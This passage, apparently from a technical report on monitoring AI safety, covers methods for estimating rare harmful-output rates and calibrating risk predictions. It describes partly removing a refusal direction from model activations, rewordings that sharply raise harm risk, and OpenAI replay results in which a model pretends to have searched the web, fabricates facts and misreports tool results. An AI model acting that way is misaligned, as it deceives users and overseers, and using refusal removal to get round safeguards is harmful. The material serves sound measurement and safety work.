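Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by comparing the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference is a direction associated with refusal, which they partly remove from the activations while the model writes. If they remove too much, the copy writes responses that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose these settings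 using a tenth of the questions.

With 1,000 responses per question, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. They left out questions with no harmful response in 10,000, so the comparison hardly tests the method on risks below about 1 in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are far lower, down to 5 in a trillion, and nobody has verified those.

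The estimate is unbiased in theory, but in practice it can easily be too low. If the original model has a way of being harmful that the altered copy rarely uses, most runs will miss it, and the occasional run that finds it will give a very high estimate. The method also needs the model's weights, which a developer has but a company that rents the model through an interface usually doesn't.

Angell and colleagues then asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. With Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million, but its riskiest rewording had a risk of 19%. Ordinary sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates did quickly produce harm. Because a measured risk applies only to the exact wording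 tested, an operator should measure prompts that users really sent rather than tidy versions written by its staff.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier tested importance sampling on a simpler problem. They estimated how often random inputs would make tiny models, with one to four layers, output a particular token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The true probabilities, which they established with about 4 billion samples, lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. With only 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling beat a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates its tail, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when examples of the behaviour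 are too hard to find.

### Counting responses until the first harmful one

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many times a model must respond to a prompt to produce a harmful response. They call this number, T, the time-to-unsafe-sampling. If each response independently has probability p of being harmful, T has a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, so a prompt with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per response takes 1,000 responses on average.

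Many runs end before any harm appears. If the operator stops after C responses, it observes only the smaller of T and C. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They call such records censored, and have methods that use them without assuming that the patient died when the trial ended or will never die.

Davidov and colleagues use these methods to calculate a lower bound L(x) for each prompt x, such that

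P(T ≥ L(x)) ≥ 90%

for a new prompt drawn from the same source. The guarantee has a small allowance for sampling error and holds with a probability the operator chooses.

They first train a model to predict quantiles of T from the prompt. The predicted 10% quantile would be the right bound if the model were accurate. Because it may not be, they generate responses to a separate set of calibration prompts and count how often a harmful response appears before each candidate bound. Then they choose the highest quantile level at which this happens no more than 10% of the time. For a new prompt, the operator runs the trained model once, without generating or grading any responses.

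Calibration prompts differ a lot in how many responses they need. Testing a bound of 2,000 can take 2,000 responses. A run that stops earlier usually can't show whether the bound holds, and responses beyond it are wasted. Davidov and colleagues therefore decide at random whether to test each prompt up to its predicted bound or not at all. If fᵢ is the predicted bound for prompt i, πᵢ its chance of being tested and B the total budget of responses, they choose the πᵢ that

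minimise the average of 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B

As with graded logs, each tested prompt has a weight of 1/πᵢ, and keeping these weights small makes the calibration more stable. The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt with a predicted bound of 2,500 is tested a fifth as often as one with a bound of 100, but still uses five times as much of the budget on average. The operator must fix the πᵢ before generating any responses, because continuing or stopping based on the results would invalidate the guarantee.

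The experiment tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences whose first halves serve as prompts. Llama 3.2 1B completed each sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify labelled the completions as toxic or not. Training the predictor used about 25 million of the roughly 30 million completions, at 500 per prompt. The uncalibrated bounds were too cautious. A simpler allocation that ignored the prompt when deciding how long to sample gave unstable and invalid bounds at small budgets. The optimised allocation kept coverage close to 90% at every budget, and its bounds became more informative as the budget grew.

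Converting these bounds into risks and adding them up would not give a reliable estimate of E. The 90% bound for a prompt with a risk of 1 in 1,000 is about 106 responses, because there is a 10% chance of harm within the first 105. Treating 1/106 as the risk would overstate it ninefold. The operator could correct for this if every bound were an exact 10% quantile, but the guarantee covers only the average over all prompts. In the two-group example, only 1% of requests are risky, so the guarantee could hold even if the bounds for all of them were far too high and the resulting risk estimates far too low. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that coverage holds within a group selected for its high or low bounds.

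The bounds also don't distinguish between low-risk prompts. In the Llama experiment, Davidov and colleagues capped them below 2,400 responses. Even if exact, a bound that low would correspond to a risk of more than 4.4 per 100,000, over twice that of an ordinary request. The method is better suited to deciding which prompts need a stricter check or a limit on repeated attempts.

### Proving that a risk is above zero

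Nazeri and colleagues calculate a different kind of lower bound, on p itself. Every response is a path through a tree that branches at each token, and the model assigns a probability to each branch. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The total probability of the harmful paths the search finds can't exceed p, because p is the total for all harmful paths.

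The whole tree is far too big to search, so the search starts with the branches that look most promising, judged by their probability and by how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful responses. If these guesses are poor, the search wastes computation, but the bound still holds. Once a response becomes harmful, it is assumed to stay harmful whatever follows, so the search can stop there and count the whole branch as harmful.

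With a budget of 1,000 tokens per prompt, ordinary sampling found no harm in the tests, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search usually found some. For a question about robbing a bank, its lower bound on the risk with Llama 3.2 3B was 1.3 in a million at a temperature of 0.4. The upper bound from ordinary sampling was 10%, which corresponds to only about 35 responses. The true risk could lie anywhere between these two bounds, which are nearly five orders of magnitude apart, and E has to be a value in that range.

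The bound also depends on the grader's accuracy. In several of the tests, the grader was a list of keywords, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would have counted as harmful. With a better grader, the method could still catch some bad predictions, since any p below the proven bound must be wrong. The method also produces examples of harmful responses, which developers can use to retrain the model.

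### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

The methods so far measure prompts that the operator already has. Jones and colleagues instead forecast how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger sample. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for the highest scores

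log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that only one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(Jones and colleagues print b with a minus sign here, which doesn't follow from their previous line.) The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 per million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 10 per million. Between these two points −log p falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. A line through them gives these forecasts:

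| Riskiest prompt in | Elicitation probability per million |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 68 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 337 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that a Claude model had written to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

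Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. This probability leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. All the tests drew the small and large samples from the same source, so they don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

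A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is much too rough for estimating E, where an error of 50% can hide a real deterioration. The forecast also concerns only the single worst prompt, whereas E is a sum over all prompts.

### When a few prompts carry most of the risk

Jones and colleagues report that much of the risk often comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. If real traffic is like this, E depends mostly on a few predictions. Suppose that out of a million requests, 999,900 have a risk of 1 per 100,000 and the other 100 have a risk of 30%. The first group contributes about 10 to E and the second contributes 30, so 0.01% of the requests account for about three-quarters of the expected harm.

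If the risk model predicts 3% for those 100 requests instead of 30%, E falls from 40 to 13. The system will still produce about 40 harmful outputs, so O/E will be about 3 even though the system has not changed. A tenfold error on a thousand randomly chosen ordinary requests would change E by less than 0.1.

This problem remains if the operator measures too few prompts, however accurately it measures each one. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 10% chance of including any of the 100 risky ones. The operator estimates E as 10 if the sample includes none of them, no matter how many responses it generates, and as about 310 if the sample includes one.

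With n prompts and k responses to each, the variance of the estimated average risk is

V₁/n + V₂/(nk)

where V₁ is the variance of risk between prompts and V₂ is the average variance of the outcomes for a single prompt. For a fixed budget of nk responses, the second term stays the same, and only more prompts will reduce the first. An operator that can afford to grade a million responses should therefore grade one response to each of a million prompts if it only wants the average. It would then expect to see all 40 harmful outputs. Repetition is worthwhile when the operator wants to know which prompts are responsible.

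Jones and colleagues also found cases where no single prompt had a high elicitation probability, but harm was likely overall because many tiny risks added up. Similarly, ordinary requests account for half the harm in the two-group example. An operator can't assume that risk is either concentrated or spread out, so it has to look for the few risky prompts without neglecting the rest. For instance, it can generate many responses to every prompt with a high guard score and to a small random sample of the others. The sampling weights described for graded logs then correct for the uneven selection.

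### Turning measurements into a cheap predictor

An operator can generate thousands of responses to each request in a sample of old ones, but not to every live request. It can use the sample's results to train the risk model, which then predicts p from the features alone. In the logistic regression, each measured prompt has a label of y/k instead of 0 or 1. For example, a prompt with 3 harmful responses out of 1,000 has a label of 0.003.

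This works because the equations that determine the weights only add and subtract the labels. Any unbiased estimate of a prompt's risk can therefore serve as a label, since the errors tend to cancel over many prompts. Estimates from an unsafe copy are valid labels, at least in theory, but lower and upper bounds are not, because their errors tend to go in the same direction.

The operator should fix the number of responses, k, before generating any. If it instead stops at the first harmful response, which is response number T, and records the risk as 1/T, it will overestimate the risk on average, because an early harmful response gives a very high estimate. For a prompt with a true risk of 1 in 1,000, the average estimate is about 7 in 1,000.

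Extra responses only partly make up for the shortage of harmful events. A thousand harmful responses to one prompt give a precise estimate of that prompt's risk, but little information about how risk varies with language or task. When the operator works out how many weights it can fit, it should count the different prompts that led to harm, or the different users if one person sent several of them. Forty such prompts are more useful for this purpose than 4,000 harmful responses to a single prompt.

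The prompts also have to come from real traffic with known sampling probabilities. The questions that Angell and colleagues used and the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts are unsuitable because, like the prompts in other safety tests, they were chosen to provoke harm.

### What regenerated responses leave out

Regeneration works best when the response depends only on the text of the conversation. An assistant that searches the web may find different pages today than it did in March, so the prompt's risk may have changed even if the model has not. Davidov and colleagues list tools that change as one reason repeated responses may not be independent. Their T is still well defined in that case, but the prompt no longer has one fixed elicitation probability for the operator to use as p.

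An agent that sends emails or changes files can't safely repeat its work a thousand times on the real accounts. The operator has to build a copy of the environment, and harm that depends on something missing from the copy will not appear. Similarly, if a live safeguard restricts an account after several flagged requests, resending a saved prompt from a fresh test account tests a more permissive system than the one the user faced.

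Regenerating a response, like replaying old conversations, replaces only one turn, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their estimator to whole conversations by having a second model play the user, but they have not tested this. The result would depend heavily on how persistent the simulated user is. A user who gives up after a refusal and one who rewords the question ten times may send the same first prompt, so we can't distinguish them by sampling responses to that prompt, however many we generate.

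## Calibration at very low probabilities

A model can rank cases well and still give the wrong expected count, as EuroSCORE showed in 2010. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives another medical example. Researchers tested two models of heart disease risk on two million British patients, and their areas under the curve were 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the higher area overestimated risk. It put 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 above the 20% threshold for treatment, while the other model, which was well calibrated, put 110 above it.

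### Kinds of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before. The first, *mean calibration*, requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall event rate, which means O/E is 1.

The second level also checks how widely the predictions spread. The operator fits

log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of p

to graded requests that the model has not seen. The *calibration slope*, b, should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme: too high for risky requests and too low for safe ones. Overfitting typically causes this. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too similar to each other. For example, a model of coronary artery disease had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, so a tenfold predicted difference in odds corresponded to a real difference of about fourfold.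 The *calibration intercept* is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. For rare harms it is almost exactly log(O/E).

The third level requires predictions to be right at every value of p, so that among requests with a predicted risk of 10 per 100,000, 10 in 100,000 end in harm. The fourth requires this for every combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian. Monitoring needs *calibration within groups*, which lies between these two levels and means that O/E is close to 1 for each language, task category or other group that the operator cares about.

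### Why the usual measures fail

Expected calibration error, the measure used for guard models, is usually calculated by grouping predictions into ten probability bands of equal width, so nearly every AI request falls into the lowest band (0–10%). When 4 in 100,000 requests end in harm, a model that predicts zero for every request has an error of 0.00004. The best guard model for prompts had an average error of 0.144. A model that overestimated every risk fiftyfold would have an error of only about 0.002, although its E would be useless.

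The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, has the same weakness. In the two-group traffic with 1% risky requests, predicting zero for every request gives a Brier score of 0.0000398. Predicting the exact risks, 2 and 200 per 100,000, gives 0.00003976, an improvement of 0.1%.

Van Calster and colleagues also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a common goodness-of-fit test that sorts cases into risk bands. It has little power to detect miscalibration, and its p-value doesn't show the type or size of any miscalibration.

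### Measures that work for rare harms

The most useful single measure is O/E, the ratio of observed to expected harmful outputs, with an exact Poisson interval. If harmful outputs are rare and independent, their count follows a Poisson distribution. The 95% interval for the mean of that distribution contains every value that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. Dividing the ends of this interval by E gives an interval for O/E.

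| Harmful outputs observed | 95% interval for the true mean | Interval for O/E if E equals O |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 | 0.43 to 1.97 |
| 40 | 28.6 to 54.5 | 0.71 to 1.36 |
| 96 | 77.8 to 117.2 | 0.81 to 1.22 |

The interval assumes that the operator counts only the first harmful output in each conversation.

To compare two models on the same requests, the operator can use the binomial log-likelihood,

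Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. When every p is tiny, this is almost equal to the sum of log p over the harmful outputs, minus E. A model that predicts zero for everything scores minus infinity as soon as one harmful output occurs. In the two-group traffic, the exact risks score about 65 points higher per million requests than a model that gives every request the average risk. A difference of only 3 points already means that one model makes the observed outcomes 20 times as probable as the other does. The log-likelihood rewards good ranking as well as good calibration, and no particular value counts as good, so it can't replace O/E.

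A calibration plot shows at which risk levels the predictions are wrong. On an ordinary plot from 0 to 100%, every AI request would sit in the bottom left corner, so both axes should be logarithmic. Each bin should contain the same number of expected harms, not the same number of requests. If E is 40, the operator can make four bins by sorting the requests by predicted risk and starting a new bin each time the predicted risks add up to 10. In the two-group traffic, the first two bins would each hold about 500,000 ordinary requests, and the last two would each hold about 5,000 risky ones. With ten bins of 100,000 requests, nine would have an expected count of 2, and the tenth would mix 90,000 ordinary requests with all the risky ones.

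Even four bins may be too many for 40 harms, since a bin with ten expected harms will often contain as few as six or as many as 14. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this using 100 simulated calibration curves for a model whose predictions are exactly right. Each curve comes from a sample with about 43 events, and samples this small can lead to misleading claims about a model's reliability.

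*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that doesn't use bins. The method sorts cases by predicted risk and finds the run of consecutive cases where the observed and expected numbers of events differ most. For rare harms, dividing this difference by √E gives a standardised score, which averages about 1.6 for a perfectly calibrated model with plenty of data.

### How much data the checks need

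The relative standard error of O/E is about 1/√E. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, 1.96/√E must equal 0.2, so E must be about 96. The number of responses the operator has to grade depends on how common the harm is:

| Precision of O/E | Expected harms | Graded turns at 3.7 per 100,000 | Graded turns at 110 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 15 | 415,000 | 14,000 |
| ±20% | 96 | 2.6 million | 87,000 |
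| ±10% | 384 | 10.4 million | 349,000 |

These numbers apply to each group separately. To check each group in the two-group traffic to within 20%, an operator has to grade 4.8 million ordinary requests but only 48,000 risky ones.

Medical statisticians have reached similar figures. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a recommendation to test a model on at least 100 events, and preferably more than 250. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200, and consider it defensible to check only the intercept and slope in smaller samples. If 4 in 100,000 responses cause harm, finding 200 events would require grading about five million responses.

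The precision of the slope depends on how much the predictions vary. Its standard error is roughly

1 / (s × √O)

where s is the standard deviation of log p among the harmful outputs. In medicine the slope can be the most demanding measure. It determined the required sample of 1,056 patients in a worked example in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025). AI traffic may be easier in this respect. If half the harm comes from requests that are 100 times as risky as the rest, s is 2.3, and 40 harmful outputs give a standard error of 0.07. If the predictions among harmful outputs typically differ only by a factor of two from their average, s is 0.7 and the standard error is 0.23.

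In *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021) derive simple sample-size formulas by assuming that patients' log-odds follow a bell curve. Traffic with a large safe group and a small dangerous one doesn't fit that assumption, so an operator should simulate its own traffic instead of using the formulas.

### A correct total that hides two errors

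Suppose a model predicts 3 per 100,000 for ordinary requests and 101 for risky ones, when the true risks are 2 and 200. Too much shrinkage on the weight for risky requests could produce such predictions, because the fit still matches the total number of harms. The model ranks requests exactly as well as the true risks do. When 1% of requests are risky, its average prediction is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 101, or 3.98 per 100,000, which is exactly right. The table shows what happens when the share of risky requests changes and the system stays the same:

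| Risky share of requests | True rate per 100,000 | Predicted rate per 100,000 | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.99 | 3.49 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 3.98 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 5.96 | 4.96 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 11.90 | 7.90 | 1.51 |
| 10% | 21.80 | 12.80 | 1.70 |

At 10%, the operator would wrongly conclude that the system had become 70% more harmful, a mistake the risk model was supposed to prevent. The model was also supposed to prevent the opposite mistake, but at 0.5% the system could become 17% more harmful before the ratio of observed to expected harms (O/E) reached 1.

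The general rule comes from writing the gap between the true and predicted rates as a sum over groups:

gap = Σ (share of group) × (true risk − predicted risk)

If the gap is zero in the reference period, it can become nonzero only when the groups' shares change, and each group then contributes its change in share times its error. When the risky share goes from 1% to 2%, the risky group adds 0.01 × 99 and the ordinary group adds 0.01 × 1, which gives the gap of 1 per 100,000 in the table. Even a large error in a group doesn't affect the gap while that group's share stays fixed, so predictions have to be calibrated within every group whose share can change.

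Measures computed over all traffic can easily miss this problem. In the reference month, O/E is 1. Every request falls in the lowest band, where average predicted risk equals observed risk, so the expected calibration error is zero apart from chance. Tax and colleagues' cumulative measure does little better with a million requests. The errors amount to 9.9 harmful outputs in each group, and dividing by √39.8 gives 1.6, which is no more than a calibrated model would score by chance.

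Checking the risky group separately is far more informative. It should have about 20 harmful outputs, against 10.1 expected, which gives an O/E of 2.0 with an interval from 1.2 to 3.1. The calibration slope also shows the problem, at about 1.31 with a standard error of 0.09. But a slope can't detect errors that are unrelated to the size of the prediction. If a model gives the same risk to a Hausa question about medicine and an English role-play, when that risk is too low for one and too high for the other, only a check by language or task will find the errors.

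### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* is calibration within many groups at once, including groups that overlap, such as questions in Hausa and questions about medicine. The strict version also requires the predictions to be right at each level of predicted risk within a group. For an expected count, a weaker version is enough, which requires

| average of c(x) × (y − p) | ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen class, where the bars mean absolute value and α is the permitted error. If c is 1 for questions in Hausa and 0 for all others, this limits the total error on Hausa. Logistic regression already achieves an α of zero, on the data used to fit it, for any group that has its own weight without shrinkage.

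Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show why this property helps when the case mix changes. Let w(x) be how many times as common requests with features x have become. If the chance of harm for a given x has not changed, then

average of (y − p) over new requests = average of w(x) × (y − p) over old requests

When the risky share doubles from 1% to 2%, w is 2 for risky requests and 0.99 for ordinary ones. For the model that predicts 3 and 101, the right-hand side is 1 per 100,000, the same gap as before. But if w belongs to the class of functions for which the model is multicalibrated, the right-hand side can't exceed α. The model's average prediction is then nearly correct for the new traffic, even though nobody knew in advance which shift would occur.

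The standard alternative is to estimate w for each new population and use it to reweight the old data. Kim and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model's error exceeds this method's error by at most α, plus a term that grows if the chosen class fails to describe the real shift. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result to calibration within groups after the shift, under a similar condition.

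A test of the idea used two American health surveys. In the first, 27.7% of people died within 15 years, compared with 17.6% in the second. Reweighting the first survey gave an estimate of the second survey's death rate that was off by 2.4 percentage points. An ordinary machine-learning model was off by 1.1 points, and the same model was off by 0.5 points after multicalibration.

This result has several limits when applied to AI traffic. The first condition, that the chance of harm for a given x stays the same, is the hypothesis that monitoring tests. If the system deteriorates, the condition fails and O rises above E, as it should. But the condition also fails when users reword requests in ways that the features don't record.

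The operator also has to choose a class of functions that covers future shifts. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of different forms in voting data. A model corrected with decision trees had small errors when the shift followed a tree, but considerable errors when the shift followed a logistic curve.

α is an absolute error, so a small α can still be large compared with a rare harm. A model that predicts zero for everything satisfies the definition for every group with an α of 0.00004. In the mortality study, the multicalibrated model had its largest relative error for people aged 18 to 24, who had the lowest death rate. It overestimated their true rate of 2.2% by 1.8 percentage points, or 79%. Even that death rate is more than 500 times the rate of harm in the two-group example.

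Software can search for miscalibrated groups automatically. Kim and colleagues fit a regression to the errors y − p, adjust the predictions wherever the regression finds a pattern, and repeat. Tax and colleagues do something similar with decision trees in a tool that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. The tool stops when the log-likelihood on held-out data no longer improves. On 11 public datasets, it reduced their measure of multicalibration error by 56% on average, but events in those datasets were common, with rates from 12% to 75%.

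By default, the tool creates a separate correction for a group only if the sum of p(1 − p) over its requests is at least 20, which for rare harms means about 20 expected events. That requires a million ordinary requests or 10,000 risky ones. An operator with 40 harmful outputs could therefore correct two groups at most. The operator should choose these groups by hand, starting with those whose share of requests is most likely to change, such as a language the service is about to launch in. To correct more groups, the operator can get more harmful outputs by regenerating responses from the saved reference system.

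### Recalibrating a model

If a check reveals miscalibration, the operator can often correct the existing predictions without fitting a new model. Van Calster and colleagues suggest starting with the simplest correction, which changes only the intercept. For rare harms, this multiplies every predicted risk by O/E, the ratio of observed to expected harmful outputs. The standard error of the correction is about 1/√O, or about 20% with 25 harmful outputs. If E was off by less than that, the correction will on average make E less accurate.

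A correction can also change the slope, by replacing the log-odds of p with a + b × log-odds of p and fitting a and b to graded outcomes. This would fully repair the model that predicts 3 and 101. An intercept correction would leave that model unchanged because its total is already right. By the rule of ten events per coefficient, fitting a and b requires 20 harmful outputs. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) cites research that found at least 10 to 20 events per variable necessary to avoid overfitting, which could raise the requirement to 40. The paper also warns that such rules oversimplify, and 40 would be too few when predictions hardly vary.

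*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as the predicted risk rises, without assuming a straight line. It orders requests by predicted risk, gives each one its outcome as a value, 0 or 1, and averages neighbouring values whenever a request has a lower value than the one before it. With few harms, both ends of the function are unreliable. Every request ranked below the lowest-ranked harmful one gets a risk of zero, and if the highest-ranked request ends in harm, it gets a risk of 100%.

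Isotonic regression has no established minimum number of events, but the 200 suggested for a calibration curve is a reasonable guide because both estimate a flexible curve. Tax and colleagues found that isotonic regression gave the best overall calibration on their public datasets, the smallest of which contained almost 1,900 events. But it reduced multicalibration error by only 10% on average, and increased it on three of the 11 datasets.

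| Correction | Harmful outputs needed, roughly | Corrected predictions in the example, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 25 | 3 and 101 |
| Intercept and slope | 20 to 40, if predictions vary widely | 2 and 200 |
| Isotonic regression | 200 | 2 and 200 |

Estimating the intercept takes about as many harms as estimating the slope here only because the figure of 25 depends on the chosen precision and the other figures are rules of thumb.

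Liu and colleagues found that *temperature scaling* helped calibrate guard models' verdicts on responses. This method divides all the log-odds by one fitted number and adds no intercept. A score of 50% therefore stays at 50% however rare harm is in the traffic, so temperature scaling alone can't turn a guard's score into a predicted risk.

All these corrections depend only on p, so two groups with the same prediction but different true risks will still have the same prediction afterwards. To separate them, the operator has to give each group its own intercept.

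Recalibration must use outcomes from the reference system, even when the requests are new, because otherwise any deterioration would become part of the standard.

### What benchmark calibration can show

*ProbGuard* reports some of the strongest calibration results for AI safety predictions. Its model predicts risk from the opening tokens of a response. The researchers compared it with 13 other methods on responses from three language models to three sets of 1,000 prompts. The paper claims the best calibration in all nine combinations of language model and prompt set, with an average Brier score 79.6% lower than the best competitor's and an average expected calibration error 71.9% lower.

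The published results support both averages. The calibration error fell from 13.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The results don't quite support the claim about all nine combinations, because a method called ShieldHead had a lower calibration error than ProbGuard in one of them (0.094 compared with 0.099). ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine.

These results provide little evidence about calibration for harms that occur a few times per 100,000 requests. An average error of 3.7 percentage points is more than 900 times a rate of 4 per 100,000. Even ProbGuard's best result, 0.7 points, is 175 times that rate. On traffic with so little harm, a model that predicted zero for every request would have a far lower calibration error than ProbGuard had on its benchmarks.

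The training data is also too coarse to show differences between small risks. The researchers estimated the risk of each partial response from 16 generated continuations, so the estimates move in steps of 6.25 percentage points. A partial response with a risk of 1 per 100,000 gets an estimate of zero 99.98% of the time, and one with a risk of 100 per 100,000 gets zero 98.4% of the time. The grader that labelled the continuations also wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe responses in one test. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 5,800 of every 100,000 safe responses in real traffic. The Hugging Face page for *ProbGuard-0.6b*, a small version of the model, recommends testing it in the setting where it will be used and notes that most of the evaluation was in English.

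A model with the right slope on common harms may still be wrong about rare ones, because small errors grow when an operator extrapolates that far. Suppose a model is exactly right at a risk of 50% and its log-odds are 5% too close to zero everywhere else. When the true risk is 5%, it predicts 5.7%, an error that few benchmarks would reveal. When the true risk is 1 per 100,000, it predicts 1.8 per 100,000, and summing such predictions would make E almost twice as large as it should be.

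A benchmark can therefore help an operator choose which prompt score to use as a feature, or reject one that ranks dangerous prompts badly, but it can't establish that E is right. To establish that, the operator needs graded production traffic. Williams and colleagues compared their ChatGPT forecasts against this kind of data.

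## Forecast and actual harm rates in OpenAI's replay studies

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published probably the most complete public test of how well forecast harm rates match those in production traffic. Their method, *deployment simulation*, replays real conversations through a new model before its release and counts how many responses are harmful. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

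### How a replay becomes a forecast

The researchers pick user turns at random from the current model's traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that point and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the response in 20 categories, of which 11 cover disallowed content such as hate and nine cover other misbehaviour such as inventing a tool's results. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking grades a sample of the new model's real responses in the same way.

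Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves in conversations from model Y's deployment. They forecast GPT-5.4's rate as r(5.4 → 5.2) and compare it with the rate in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Dividing the real rate by the forecast gives an O/E ratio in which E is the new model's rate on the old requests. In monitoring, E is instead the rate the reference system would have had on the new requests, which would be r(5.2 → 5.4) with GPT-5.2 as the reference. A ratio above 1 in this study therefore means that the forecast was too low, not that the system got worse. An operator that replays requests through a saved reference system still needs the replay to be faithful, which the study tests.

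A replay would be misleading if the model recognised it as a test and behaved differently. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional safety and capability tests that way.

### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The table gives rates per 100,000 responses for the 11 kinds of disallowed content. The intervals are rough and reflect only sampling error, assuming 700,000 graded production responses and 200,000 replayed ones, in line with the sample sizes above.

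| Category | Observed | Forecast | O/E | 95% interval for O/E | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.2 | 56.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.7 | 12.6 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 to 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.95 | 0.6 to 1.5 | 13.3 |
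| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.7 | 7.2 |
| Other sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 88.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 to 15 | 0.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 | 17.9 |
| Sum | 311.5 | 221.5 | 1.4 | | 241.6 |

Chance could explain seven of the ratios, because the forecasts for rare categories depend on very few harmful responses. The extremism forecast probably comes from two such responses. Adding the usual half-count gives 2.5 in 200,000, or about 1.3 per 100,000, so the half-count makes up a fifth of the forecast. But the forecasts for harassment, emotional reliance, hate and sexual content were all too low, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the first three and only just a possible one for sexual content.

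The summed rate was 1.4 times the forecast and 1.3 times GPT-5.2's old rate. An operator using these forecasts as expected counts would have seen a 40% excess from the first day, enough to trigger alarms on many monitoring charts even if the system never changed.

The largest forecasting error was in one of the other nine categories, *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The observed rate of fabricated facts was 2.5 times the forecast. However, the replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results far more often than GPT-5.2. The rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the forecast of 198.2.

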